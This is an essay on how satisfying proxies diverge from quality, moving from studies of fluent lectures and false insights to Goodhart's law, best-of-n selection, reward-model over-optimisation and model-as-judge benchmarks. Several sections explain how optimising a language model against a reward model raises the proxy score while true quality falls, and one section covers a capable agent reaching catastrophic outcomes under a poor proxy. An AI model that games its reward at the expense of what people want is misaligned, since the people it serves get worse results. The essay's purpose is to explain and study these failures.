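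Shana Carpenter and colleagues made that comparison in 2013 with two short videos of an instructor explaining a scientific concept. In one, the instructor stood upright, made eye contact and spoke fluently without notes. In the other, the instructor slumped, looked away and spoke haltingly from notes. Viewers of the fluent video expected to remember more but did not remember significantly more.

The result has held up only in part. *The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) used a 22-minute lecture that the same person delivered either confidently or hesitantly. Students rated the instructor more highly after the confident version, and their test scores did not consistently differ, but this time the fluent delivery did not make them more confident overall about what they had learned. A later experiment, *Instructor fluency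 leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning* (Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues), found the effect on confidence again. Hesitant delivery can also harm learning, as in an experiment that also varied the lecturer's gender, where students scored lower on a quiz after the hesitant lecture.

ANU's *Actively engaged students don't realise how much they're learning* describes a study by Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) in which each student in an introductory physics course attended both a conventional lecture and an active class, where students worked on the material themselves. They learned more in the active class, according to the tests, but thought they had learned more from the lecture.

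The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method* summarises the researchers' explanation that students took the extra mental effort as a sign that they were learning badly. The Hechinger Report's *College students often don’t know when they’re learning* describes interviews in which some students complained that the active class felt "disjointed" and worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. The two kinds of class differed in many ways besides ease, so the experiment can't show that ease alone misled the students.

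Later evidence is mixed. In the survey data from *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 77 percent of students in courses with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5 percent in courses with a lot of it. That fits the physics result, though students were not assigned to courses at random. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a randomised crossover trial in which medical students felt they had learned more in the active session. They rated that session higher on both days of teaching and on all four questions, which covered learning, enjoyment and the instructor's effectiveness. The researchers suggest that these students, who already had degrees and a year of medical school behind them, may have been better at judging their own learning.

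If the same is true of reading, an article that makes people work through a loan calculation may get worse ratings than one that skims over the arithmetic, especially from beginners, who most need the practice.

### Borrowed insight

The "aha" moment is closer to what Nguyen means by epiphany. It usually accompanies correct answers, which is presumably why people trust it. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) tested whether it could also make an unrelated claim more believable. Their 300 participants rated how true statements were, some of which had a scrambled word, as in "iliuthm is the lightest of metals". Solving an anagram is no evidence for the statement it appears in, but people gave higher truth ratings to statements whose anagram they had solved, even when the statements were false. The effect was stronger when solving the anagram gave them an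 "aha" moment (a standardised difference of 0.63, which is moderately large).

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues repeated the test in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (2022). They used claims that are hard to prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", with the last word scrambled. They recruited 1,500 people, then another 1,500 for a direct replication. On a truth scale from 1 to 12, claims that came with an "aha" moment averaged 7.21, against 6.35 for those without one. In the replication, the averages were 7.34 and 6.52.

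Researchers can't assign "aha" moments at random, and participants reported them only after rating the claim, so people who already found a claim convincing might have been more inclined to report one. A further experiment makes this less likely. When participants had to wait ten seconds between solving the anagram and seeing the claim, the ratings with and without an "aha" moment were nearly the same (6.20 and 6.02). Without the delay, they were 7.54 and 6.60. For correctly solved anagrams alone, however, the difference between the two conditions was not significant. The original team also ran the replication, so it isn't independent.

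Ease of reading can't fully explain these results, since a scrambled word makes a sentence harder to read. A writer can therefore make readers more likely to believe a claim by giving them a small puzzle, as well as by making the text easier to read. Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society, gives the example of advertisements on buses and Tube trains that contain a little riddle or take a moment to understand.

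The feeling can also mislead the person who has the idea. *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed diaries that 53 professional writers and 45 physicists kept for two weeks. Each day they recorded their most creative idea, noted whether it had come with an "aha" moment, and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later they rated the same ideas again.

| | At the time | Six months later |
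|---|---|---|
| Writers, "aha" ideas | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, other ideas | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, "aha" ideas | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, other ideas | 3.16 | 3.80 |

The writers initially rated their "aha" ideas 1.12 points higher than their other ideas, but after six months the gap was only 0.26. The physicists' gap shrank much less, from 0.82 to 0.65. McGuinness and colleagues think this is because physicists tend to work on problems with a definite answer, while a writer's problem has many acceptable solutions. The later ratings are the participants' own opinions, and the two groups differed in age and other ways. But the pattern fits Nguyen's point about bridges and morals, that the feeling is more reliable where something else can correct it.

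### When the feeling carries information

Graham and Nguyen disagree less than they seem to, because both treat discomfort as a reason to investigate. When a sentence sounds wrong, Graham asks what it was supposed to mean, and Nguyen thinks confusion should prompt people to do the same. But once the discomfort is gone, Graham takes the smooth passage as a sign that its ideas are probably right, while Nguyen fears that the reader will stop checking them.

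Whether Graham is right depends on what the writer refuses to change while smoothing the passage. Suppose the loan article contains the dull sentence "After two years you will owe about £1,608." The livelier "In two years, your debt will double" has a better rhythm but is false, because at 2 percent a month the debt takes almost three years to double. A writer who keeps whichever version readers like most will print it anyway. If the writer refuses to make the article less true, they will have to look for another sentence that is both lively and correct. That search may well improve the explanation, because the writer has to think again about what the figure means.

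A writer can rule out false versions of a sentence first, then choose the one that sounds best from those that remain. If the writer chooses by sound alone, the only safeguard against falsehood is that good prose tends to be true.

The constraint works only if the writer notices when it is broken. Rereading helps with this, but it may also make mistakes harder to notice. In experiments, repetition made isolated statements easier to process and therefore more believable. By the fiftieth reading, a writer's own mistake may feel true partly because it is familiar. This is a guess, since the experiments didn't use people's own essays, but it is a reason to check facts and calculations outside the draft.

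Readers are in a weaker position, because they can't see what the writer held fixed. Imagine 100 explanations, of which 60 are correct and 40 are mistaken. Suppose that 70 percent of the correct ones feel clear but only 35 percent of the mistaken ones do, because a gap in the reasoning often leaves a bump in the prose. Then suppose that the authors of the mistaken ones polish them without correcting them:

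| Mistaken explanations that feel clear | Clear and correct | Clear but mistaken | Chance that a clear one is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 42 | 14 | 75% |
| 70% | 42 | 28 | 60% |
| 90% | 42 | 36 | 54% |

In the first row, clarity raises the chance that an explanation is correct from 60 to 75 percent. In the second, it makes no difference. In the third, it slightly lowers that chance, and an awkward explanation is much more likely to be correct, as 18 of the 22 are. The numbers are invented, but the third row illustrates Nguyen's worry that people who don't care about accuracy can put more of their effort into being clear.

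Selection can produce pleasing but mistaken text even when no author is dishonest. If a website shows readers only the explanations that earlier readers found most satisfying, the mistaken ones that remain will be those that read smoothly. Training a language model on raters' preferences has the same weakness wherever the raters can't check the content.

Goodhart's law can also affect one person's thinking, and quickly. *The natural state is Goodhart*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its author helping a mentor think through a problem. At first the mentor said aloud when a remark was useful, but this kept interrupting the conversation, so she began snapping her fingers instead. Almost immediately, the author noticed themselves trying to earn snaps rather than solve the problem and say true things.

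The mentor was sincere, and each snap presumably meant that a remark had helped. The snaps were a good proxy at first, but became a worse one when the author started thinking about them instead of the problem. This is only one person's account of a spoken conversation, but a writer who drafts with a particular admirer in mind, or who waits for the feeling that a sentence is good, can make the same shift without noticing. The author also admits to picking up words such as "priors" and "updates", in both speech and writing, because they sounded rational, even though using them doesn't make anyone reason better.

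Nguyen's remedy is to develop a second instinct to counter the first. People have learned to be wary of snacks that are a little too delicious, and Nguyen thinks they can learn to be wary of ideas that are effortless and explain everything. This probably helps somewhat. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* reports that false insights feel weaker than true ones, so people have a difference to notice. But *The illusion of insight* (Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues, 2023) found that even detailed warnings reduced false "aha" moments without preventing them. General suspicion can also make readers distrust good writing, since plenty of writing is clear because its author understood the subject.

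Before polishing a draft, a writer can list what the final version has to contain. For the loan article, the list might be the figure of £1,608, the reason it is higher than £1,480, and a method that readers can use on another loan. The writer can then revise by ear as freely as Graham does, and check the finished draft against the list.

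## How far a proxy can be pushed

A writer can use a checklist to decide which drafts to reject, but must still decide how hard to push for satisfaction among the drafts that pass. The writer could rate five of them or five hundred. Whether rating more drafts helps, stops helping or does harm depends mostly on the kind of errors in the ratings.

### The best of sixteen drafts, or of a hundred

Suppose that satisfaction and quality both follow bell curves across the writer's drafts, with a correlation of 0.6. Quality here means how well a draft teaches readers to price a loan. Measure both in standard deviations above the average draft. If the writer keeps the most satisfying of n drafts, standard statistical tables give its expected satisfaction, and its expected quality is 0.6 times that figure:

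| Drafts rated | Expected satisfaction of the winner | Expected quality of the winner | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 |

In this model, rating more drafts never lowers the quality of the one chosen. The highest-rated of sixteen drafts is 1.06 standard deviations above average, so it teaches better than about 86 percent of drafts. But as the number of drafts grows, a writer who trusts the winning rating increasingly overestimates the draft's quality, by 0.71 standard deviations after sixteen drafts and by a full standard deviation after a hundred.

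The gains also slow down, because the top score grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of n. Going from 16 drafts to 100 adds 0.44 to expected quality, and the next 0.44 takes another 900 drafts.

This is only the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The model rules out anything worse by assumption, because its relationship between satisfaction and quality is the same straight line for the highest-rated drafts as for ordinary ones.

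### Ten hours of work

Now suppose that the writer has a single draft and ten hours to spend on it, with c hours for checking the content and p hours for polishing the prose. Polish is useless without sound content, and readers can't use content they can't follow, so let quality be c × p. Readers respond to quality, but they also enjoy polish for its own sake, so let satisfaction be c × p + 10p. Since c is 10 − p,

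quality = 10p − p²

satisfaction = 20p − p²

Quality changes at a rate of 10 − 2p, which reaches zero at p = 5, while satisfaction changes at a rate of 20 − 2p, which stays positive until p = 10.

| Hours of polish | Quality | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 5 | 25 | 75 |
| 8 | 16 | 96 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 |

For the first five hours of polishing, the rating rises whenever quality does, so a writer who had never polished for longer would think it an excellent guide. Beyond that, each hour of polishing replaces an hour of checking that would have improved the article more. The rating still rises, so the satisfaction column doesn't show where quality starts to fall. A writer who follows the rating to the end has a beautifully written article with no checked content.

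The damage depends on how much readers like polish for its own sake. If k measures that liking and satisfaction is c × p + kp, then for any k up to 10, satisfaction peaks at p = 5 + k/2 hours of polishing, where quality is 25 − k²/4. With k = 2, the writer who maximises satisfaction polishes for six hours and loses one point of quality out of 25. With k = 10, the writer loses all 25. So a slightly biased proxy can be safe to maximise, at least when the writer has only ten hours to spend.

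### Rare but very large errors

Selection among finished drafts can also go wrong if the assumption of bell curves is wrong. Under a bell curve, large errors are extremely rare, and one six standard deviations above average turns up about once in a billion draws. Other distributions have heavier tails, meaning extreme values are much more common. In a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by a fixed number, such as eight, however large the error already is.

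Suppose one draft in a thousand contains a joke that readers love so much that it outweighs everything else in their rating. A writer with ten drafts will almost never have one of these, so the rating will work normally. A writer with 10,000 drafts will have about ten, and they will take the top places. The joke has nothing to do with loans, so the winning draft will teach readers about as well as an average one, and less well than the winner would have if the writer had stopped at ten drafts.

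In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general results about how selecting items by a proxy affects their quality. They treat the proxy as quality plus an independent error, and select the items that score above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of the selected items falls back towards the average for all items as the threshold rises, so very strong selection achieves almost nothing. If the error's tail thins out faster than any exponential curve and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit.

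Pushing a proxy too far can lower quality. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the proxy has independent power-law errors. Among the top-scoring items, the proxy and quality are then negatively correlated. A poor draft needs a bigger error than a good one to pass a high threshold. Under a power law, the bigger the error has to be, the further it typically overshoots, so the poor drafts that pass tend to score higher. In the case the paper plots, expected quality rises and then drops sharply as the proxy is pushed higher, even though the proxy's overall correlation with quality is above 0.99.

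From this they draw a rule of thumb for selecting with such errors. If the correlation is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the writer should keep at least the top 14 percent, and picking the top 1 percent needs a correlation of about 0.99995. The rule assumes a nearly perfect proxy, so it shouldn't be taken literally at 0.6, where the minimum comes out at 133 percent of the drafts. Still, these requirements are much stricter than in the first table, where the errors followed a bell curve and a correlation of 0.6 was enough to make the top-scoring draft of a hundred a good choice.

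Researchers sort these outcomes into regimes. In the *benign* regime, the proxy becomes less informative near the top, but pushing it still improves the goal. In the *weak* regime, further pushing is useless, and in the *strong* regime it is harmful. The terms vary a little between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law strong whenever the correlation among the top scorers turns negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses the word only when the goal falls to its lowest possible value.

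The proofs cover particular distributions:

| Distribution of the goal | Distribution of the error | As selection on the proxy gets stricter | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, and possibly correlated with the goal | The goal keeps rising, if it varies more than the error does | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Any with a finite mean and no upper limit | Independent, with a very light tail | The goal rises without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
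| Even between 0 and 1 | Independent, exponential | The goal rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Even between 0 and 1 | Independent, power law | The correlation turns negative near the top | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Power law | Independent, power law | The proxy becomes almost perfect if the goal has the heavier tail, and misleading if the error does | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Exponential | Power law, with large errors where the goal is low | The goal falls to its minimum | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

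With the power-law goal in the fifth row, a few drafts are far better than the rest. If the rating's errors are moderate, a very high rating probably belongs to one of those drafts, so the writer should select as strictly as possible.

The last row assumes that the error depends on the goal, as it would if the emptiest drafts were also the most likely to please readers. In that example, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, the reverse of what the independent cases suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the goal falls without limit even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. Only the thickness of the errors' tail varies, and it is thickest where the goal is lowest. In this case, a writer who tested the rating for bias on ordinary drafts would find none.

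Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude from these results that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Developers can't write down everything people want, so they can't measure how the errors are distributed, and the errors can grow in any direction the proxy leaves out. They acknowledge that their proofs hold only for specific families of distributions, so their conclusion is an argument about likelihood, not a theorem.

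The little direct evidence on reward models is more reassuring. Kwa and colleagues had the reward model Starling 7B-alpha score 16,000 chatbot-written texts, and the scores looked close to a bell curve. They also searched for texts that the model would score extremely high, but the search raised the score very little. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't guarantee them. These were also small reward models from several years ago, and the reassuring theorems in the paper assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably untrue of real errors.

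### Bell curves can fail too

Quality can fall even when the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, if the curve for good texts differs from the curve for bad ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) covers questions whose answers are either right or wrong, and models the proxy's scores with one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

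Suppose that right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. If we pick the higher-scoring of two answers, the difference in averages matters most, and picking this way helps. If we pick the highest-scoring of thousands, the difference in spread matters more, because the very highest scores mostly belong to wrong answers. As the number of answers grows, the chance of picking a right one therefore rises and then falls towards zero.

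The turning point follows from a standard approximation, that the highest of n draws from a bell curve is about its mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 log n). Write μ and σ for the mean and the standard deviation, with the subscript R for right answers and W for wrong ones. The two maximums are equal when

μ_R + σ_R√(2 log n) = μ_W + σ_W√(2 log n)

which gives

n* = exp[(μ_R − μ_W)² / 2(σ_W − σ_R)²]

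Suppose that correct loan explanations score one point higher on average than mistaken ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the mistaken ones have a standard deviation of 1.5, they catch up at about 7 drafts. At 1.4 they catch up at about 23, and at 1.3 at about 260. The formula is rough for small numbers of drafts, and the point where mistaken explanations catch up needn't be the exact peak. Still, a modest difference in spread evidently determines whether a proxy fails within a few drafts or only after more drafts than most writers could ever produce.

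Mistaken explanations may well vary more than correct ones. Some are muddled and annoy everybody, while others are smoother than any honest explanation because, as Nguyen pointed out, their writers were free to drop whatever spoiled the effect. Yano and colleagues found something similar on mathematics and programming problems. They used several highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased.

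They also propose a way to decide when to stop sampling without knowing which answers are right. After at least 32 answers, a program fits two bell curves to the scores, assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers, and stops if n has passed the estimated crossover. On problems where ordinary best-of-n deteriorated, this rule did better and needed fewer answers, but it didn't help where accuracy kept improving. The rule can backfire if the curve with the higher mean belongs to the wrong answers.

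*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) likewise adjusts the selection to each request, taking the top answer when the scores have a light tail and choosing more cautiously when the tail is heavy. Yano and colleagues add that a heavy tail is harmless when it comes from right answers. Their stopping rule assumes that answers are simply right or wrong, so it is hard to apply to an essay or a story, though a writer could apply it to whether an explanation gets the cost of the loan right. *Best-of-Tails* needs only the scores, and it did better than fixed selection rules in tests based on human preferences.

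### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall in quality directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the founding result on over-optimisation in language models. Asking people to score every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers made a reward model with 6 billion parameters the gold evaluator instead. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those choices. They then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold evaluator.

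They found that the gold score depended in a regular way on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at zero for the original model. In both formulas, α describes how fast that score rises at first and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The values of α and β depend on the method and the proxy.

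For best-of-n, the slope of the gold score is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The score returns to its starting level at twice that distance.

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is α − β log d − β. It reaches zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is β times that distance. The score returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. The formula can't be right very close to the origin, where its slope becomes infinite, but the alternatives Gao and colleagues tried fitted worse.

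For best-of-n, the KL divergence needs no measurement. Rank all the answers the model could give by their proxy score, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Keeping the best of n makes an answer at position u more likely by a factor of n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 answers must all fall below it. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor among the selected answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Among the selected answers the average of log u is −1/n, so

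KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithms are natural ones. For sixteen drafts this comes to 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84. To see what the curve implies, take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| n | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

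The first sixteen answers bring 90 percent of the possible gain. After the peak, the score declines so slowly that it would return to zero only at about 24 million answers, because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. A person choosing among drafts on this curve would have little to worry about. Reinforcement learning can push the proxy much further, because each step builds on the last.

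The strongest evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted something new. Gao and colleagues settled on it after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 answers, and the formula held. They also learned what moves the peak:

- Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so developers could push them further.
- More training data helped as well, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly did better than chance.
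- A larger model writing the answers did not over-optimise sooner. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point, both while the gold score was rising and while it was falling. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning reached the higher peak gold score. KL divergence is therefore a good measure of optimisation within one method but a bad one for comparing methods, because a model can change a lot in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score.

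The decline also shows that luck can't be the whole explanation. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent bell-curve noise, the gold score would keep rising, as it did for the writer with a hundred drafts. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They note that a 2020 theoretical model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell produces very similar curves. In that model, as in the ten-hour example, the proxy leaves out something that matters.

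The reinforcement-learning formula also predicts the effect of collecting fresh preference data during training. Suppose developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new proxy before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total gold score is k rounds of (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), which simplifies to d(α − β log d + β log k). The new proxies therefore add βd log k to the gold score, which counteracts the β term but does not reduce the ordinary regressional shortfall. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very large k because the gain cannot grow forever.

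In all these experiments, the goal is itself a reward model. The curves measure how far a small scorer can stand in for a large one, and they leave out any difference between the large scorer and what people want. If the large scorer gave higher scores to a soothing tone, a model that became more soothing would count as having improved. If real readers were the judges, the peak could come earlier.

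### What more preference data buys

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons helped but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They prove that the gain in the gold score over the original model can be no larger than

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold score across possible answers, K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, and M is the number of comparisons in the preference data. The letter p, which earlier stood for hours of polish, is now the probability that any particular answer is a possible reply to the request being answered, so it measures how far data collected on some requests carry over to others. The expression min{…} means the smaller of the two quantities. The proof assumes that the gold scores of possible answers are independent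 draws from the same bell curve, and that whoever chose the pairs to compare didn't know the scores or the request that would follow.

The proof sets two upper limits on the gain in average gold score, and the lower one applies. The first depends on the KL budget. The original model picks answers without information about their gold scores, so the scores of its picks follow the bell curve, with standard deviation σ. If a new model's KL divergence from the original is K, a general inequality limits its gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive number t. This bound is lowest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K). This explains the √KL in the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curves.

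The second ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of these are possible replies to the request. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the expected score of such an answer is only average. At best, then, the model can pick the highest of about 2pM draws from a bell curve, and the same kind of inequality limits the expected gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This formula and the table of drafts share the square root of a logarithm because both describe essentially the same task, picking the best from a limited pool.

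Suppose p is 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons, 1 + 2pM is 201 and the data ceiling is 3.26σ. With 100,000 comparisons, 1 + 2pM is 2,001 and the ceiling is 3.90σ, so ten times as much data raises the ceiling by about 20 percent.

The formula also gives the point beyond which pushing harder can't raise the limit on the gain. This is where the two ceilings are equal, at K = log(1 + 2pM), which is 5.3 for the smaller dataset and 7.6 for the larger. For best-of-n, those values mean about 550 and 5,400 answers. The formula doesn't show whether the gold score levels off or falls after that point. A matching proof shows that well-chosen comparisons can achieve a gain of the same general form, but only if p√(2M) is at least 4. With p = 0.01, that takes 80,000 comparisons, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the smaller dataset can produce a gain near its ceiling.

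To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold evaluator with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. They then recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3 percent for a curve based on √M and 57.1 percent for a straight line.

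For that proxy, a curve based on log M without the square root fitted almost as well, at 99.0 percent, and slightly better than the square-root curve when the researchers added noise to the gold evaluator's choices. For the two larger proxies with noiseless choices, the square root fitted significantly better. The experiment shows that returns to data diminish steeply, but it supports the exact formula less firmly. It also uses a gold evaluator as the goal, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences to future work. People disagree and can be wrong in the same direction, so extra comparisons from them might help even less.

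### When a weaker optimiser does better

The worst outcome discussed so far is a bad article. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent capable enough to bring about almost anything and rewarded only for outcomes, however it produces them. They compare it with an agent that knows nothing about the world or about what its designer wants. The ignorant agent achieves little but also does little harm. A robot with random controls, for example, would just fall over. The capable agent can do far worse if its proxy is poor. They call its performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold somewhere between the ignorant agent's performance and that of a capable agent pursuing an arbitrary objective.

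Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's wishes that the proxy must contain to avoid this. The minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The second is 1 divided by the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome. The second factor is large because any one acceptable outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to contain a long list of alternatives.

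The proxy needs at least D/a bits, where a is that highest chance and D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses. One coin comes up heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with a probability close to the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a million, the proxy then needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than an ordinary preference dataset holds. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive figures, of millions of terabytes or more, by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. The theorem also assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. An extension groups similar outcomes together but still allows no learning from one group to another. Reward models are useful largely because they do generalise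 from some outcomes to others, so the theorem is better evidence that catastrophe is possible than that it is likely.

Their second theorem, Goldilocks' Law, is more useful to someone with an imperfect proxy. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best policies available to an ignorant agent, and optimisation pressure determines how far it shifts towards the ones the proxy favours. For any amount of information about the designer's wishes, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount which does better than the ignorant agent at some level of pressure. This requires only that the starting policies are not always equally good. A slight shift towards what the proxy favours will help on average if the proxy is right more often than not about which of these policies are better. Very strong pressure takes the agent to extreme outcomes about which the proxy contains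 almost no information.

The theorem shows that a suitable combination exists, but it doesn't identify the right level of pressure for an existing proxy. Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't find the breaking point in advance and therefore need a fixed limit on optimisation. Gao and colleagues provide a partial counterexample. They successfully predicted the results for 60,000 answers from results for up to 1,000, but only because they had a gold evaluator to score the answers along the way. The writer with ten hours could find the peak at p = 5 in the same way, by testing every hour or so whether readers can price a loan.

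## Using a model as judge or as reward

A writer can test one article on readers every hour, but training a language model takes too many comparisons to work at that pace. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write short stories. At every step, a model wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and a judge picked the better one in each pair. A run of 460 steps involves about 88,000 pairs. If each story were 550 words long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than three years of full-time work to read them all.

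A program cannot check stories against an answer key, because two quite different stories written from the same prompt can both be good. Developers therefore often use another language model as the judge.

A model judge can compare finished texts, or its verdicts can be used as the reward for training another model. A judge that compares texts well can still be a bad source of reward.

### Prompting a judge or training one

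The easiest option to set up is a prompted judge. Someone gives an ordinary chatbot two texts, describes what to look for and asks which is better. This needs no preference data, and the question can be specific, such as whether a borrower could use an explanation of one loan to work out the cost of another.

The alternative is to train a judge on preference data. For the usual kind of reward model, which gives each text a score r, developers fit this formula to the recorded choices:

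chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that A is preferred is 73 percent, and with a two-point lead it is 88 percent. Developers can also train a model to read both texts and reply "A" or "B", and they can have it write out its reasoning first. A model that writes its verdict this way is called a *generative reward model*.

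*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. The test has 2,480 pairs of stories, each pair written for the same prompt, and a judge is right if it picks the story with more votes. The trained judges learned from another 43,827 pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
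|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted (the best of ten) | 73% |
| Llama 8B, trained to score each story | 78% |
| Best model trained to answer A or B | 78% |
| Model trained to reason before answering | 72% |

Training raised a small model's accuracy from a little above chance to well above the best chatbot's. Reasoning made the trained judges less accurate. They had learned to reason by copying GPT-4.1's explanations, which Fein and colleagues suspect added noise. The prompted judges were right more often when their explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations made little difference.

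Fein and colleagues also chose the wording of the question, by trying several prompts for each family of models and keeping the most accurate. Some prompts listed literary qualities such as imagery and tension, while others asked the model to predict which story would get more votes on Reddit. These are different goals, and a writer who doesn't care about Reddit has no reason to use the prompt that best predicts its votes.

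### What an agreement figure measures

Votes reflect more than the quality of a story. Stories posted early have longer to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the later one. They required at least ten votes for each story and a clear difference in votes between the two. The more popular story was still the longer one in 65 percent of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

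To test whether the filters mattered, they trained a small scorer on rougher data. With more than a million pairs but no length filter, its accuracy stopped rising at 70 percent, and it usually picked the longer story. With 395,000 pairs made without regard to posting times, its accuracy stopped rising at 65 percent.

Even filtered votes contain mistakes, which limits how high agreement can go. Suppose that the vote winner is the story most readers would prefer in 85 percent of pairs. A judge that picks the readers' favourite with probability a agrees with the votes when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated,

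agreement = 0.85a + 0.15(1 − a)

Agreement of 78 percent then means that a is 0.9, so the judge is better than the agreement figure suggests. The 85 percent is invented, and agreement can also overstate the judge's quality. If the judge has learned the voters' quirks, its mistakes will match theirs. Fein and colleagues note that people vote partly for social reasons, and that Reddit's users tend to be male, educated and middle-class.

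The chatbots in the table are now well behind the best, so 73 percent is probably too low for a good prompted judge today. Trained judges may have less room to improve. Raychev and colleagues trained a judge with 32 billion parameters, four times as many as the Llama scorer, and it agreed with the votes on 79 percent of 1,000 pairs from the same collection. The two trained judges were tested on different pairs, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but noisy votes would produce a plateau like this.

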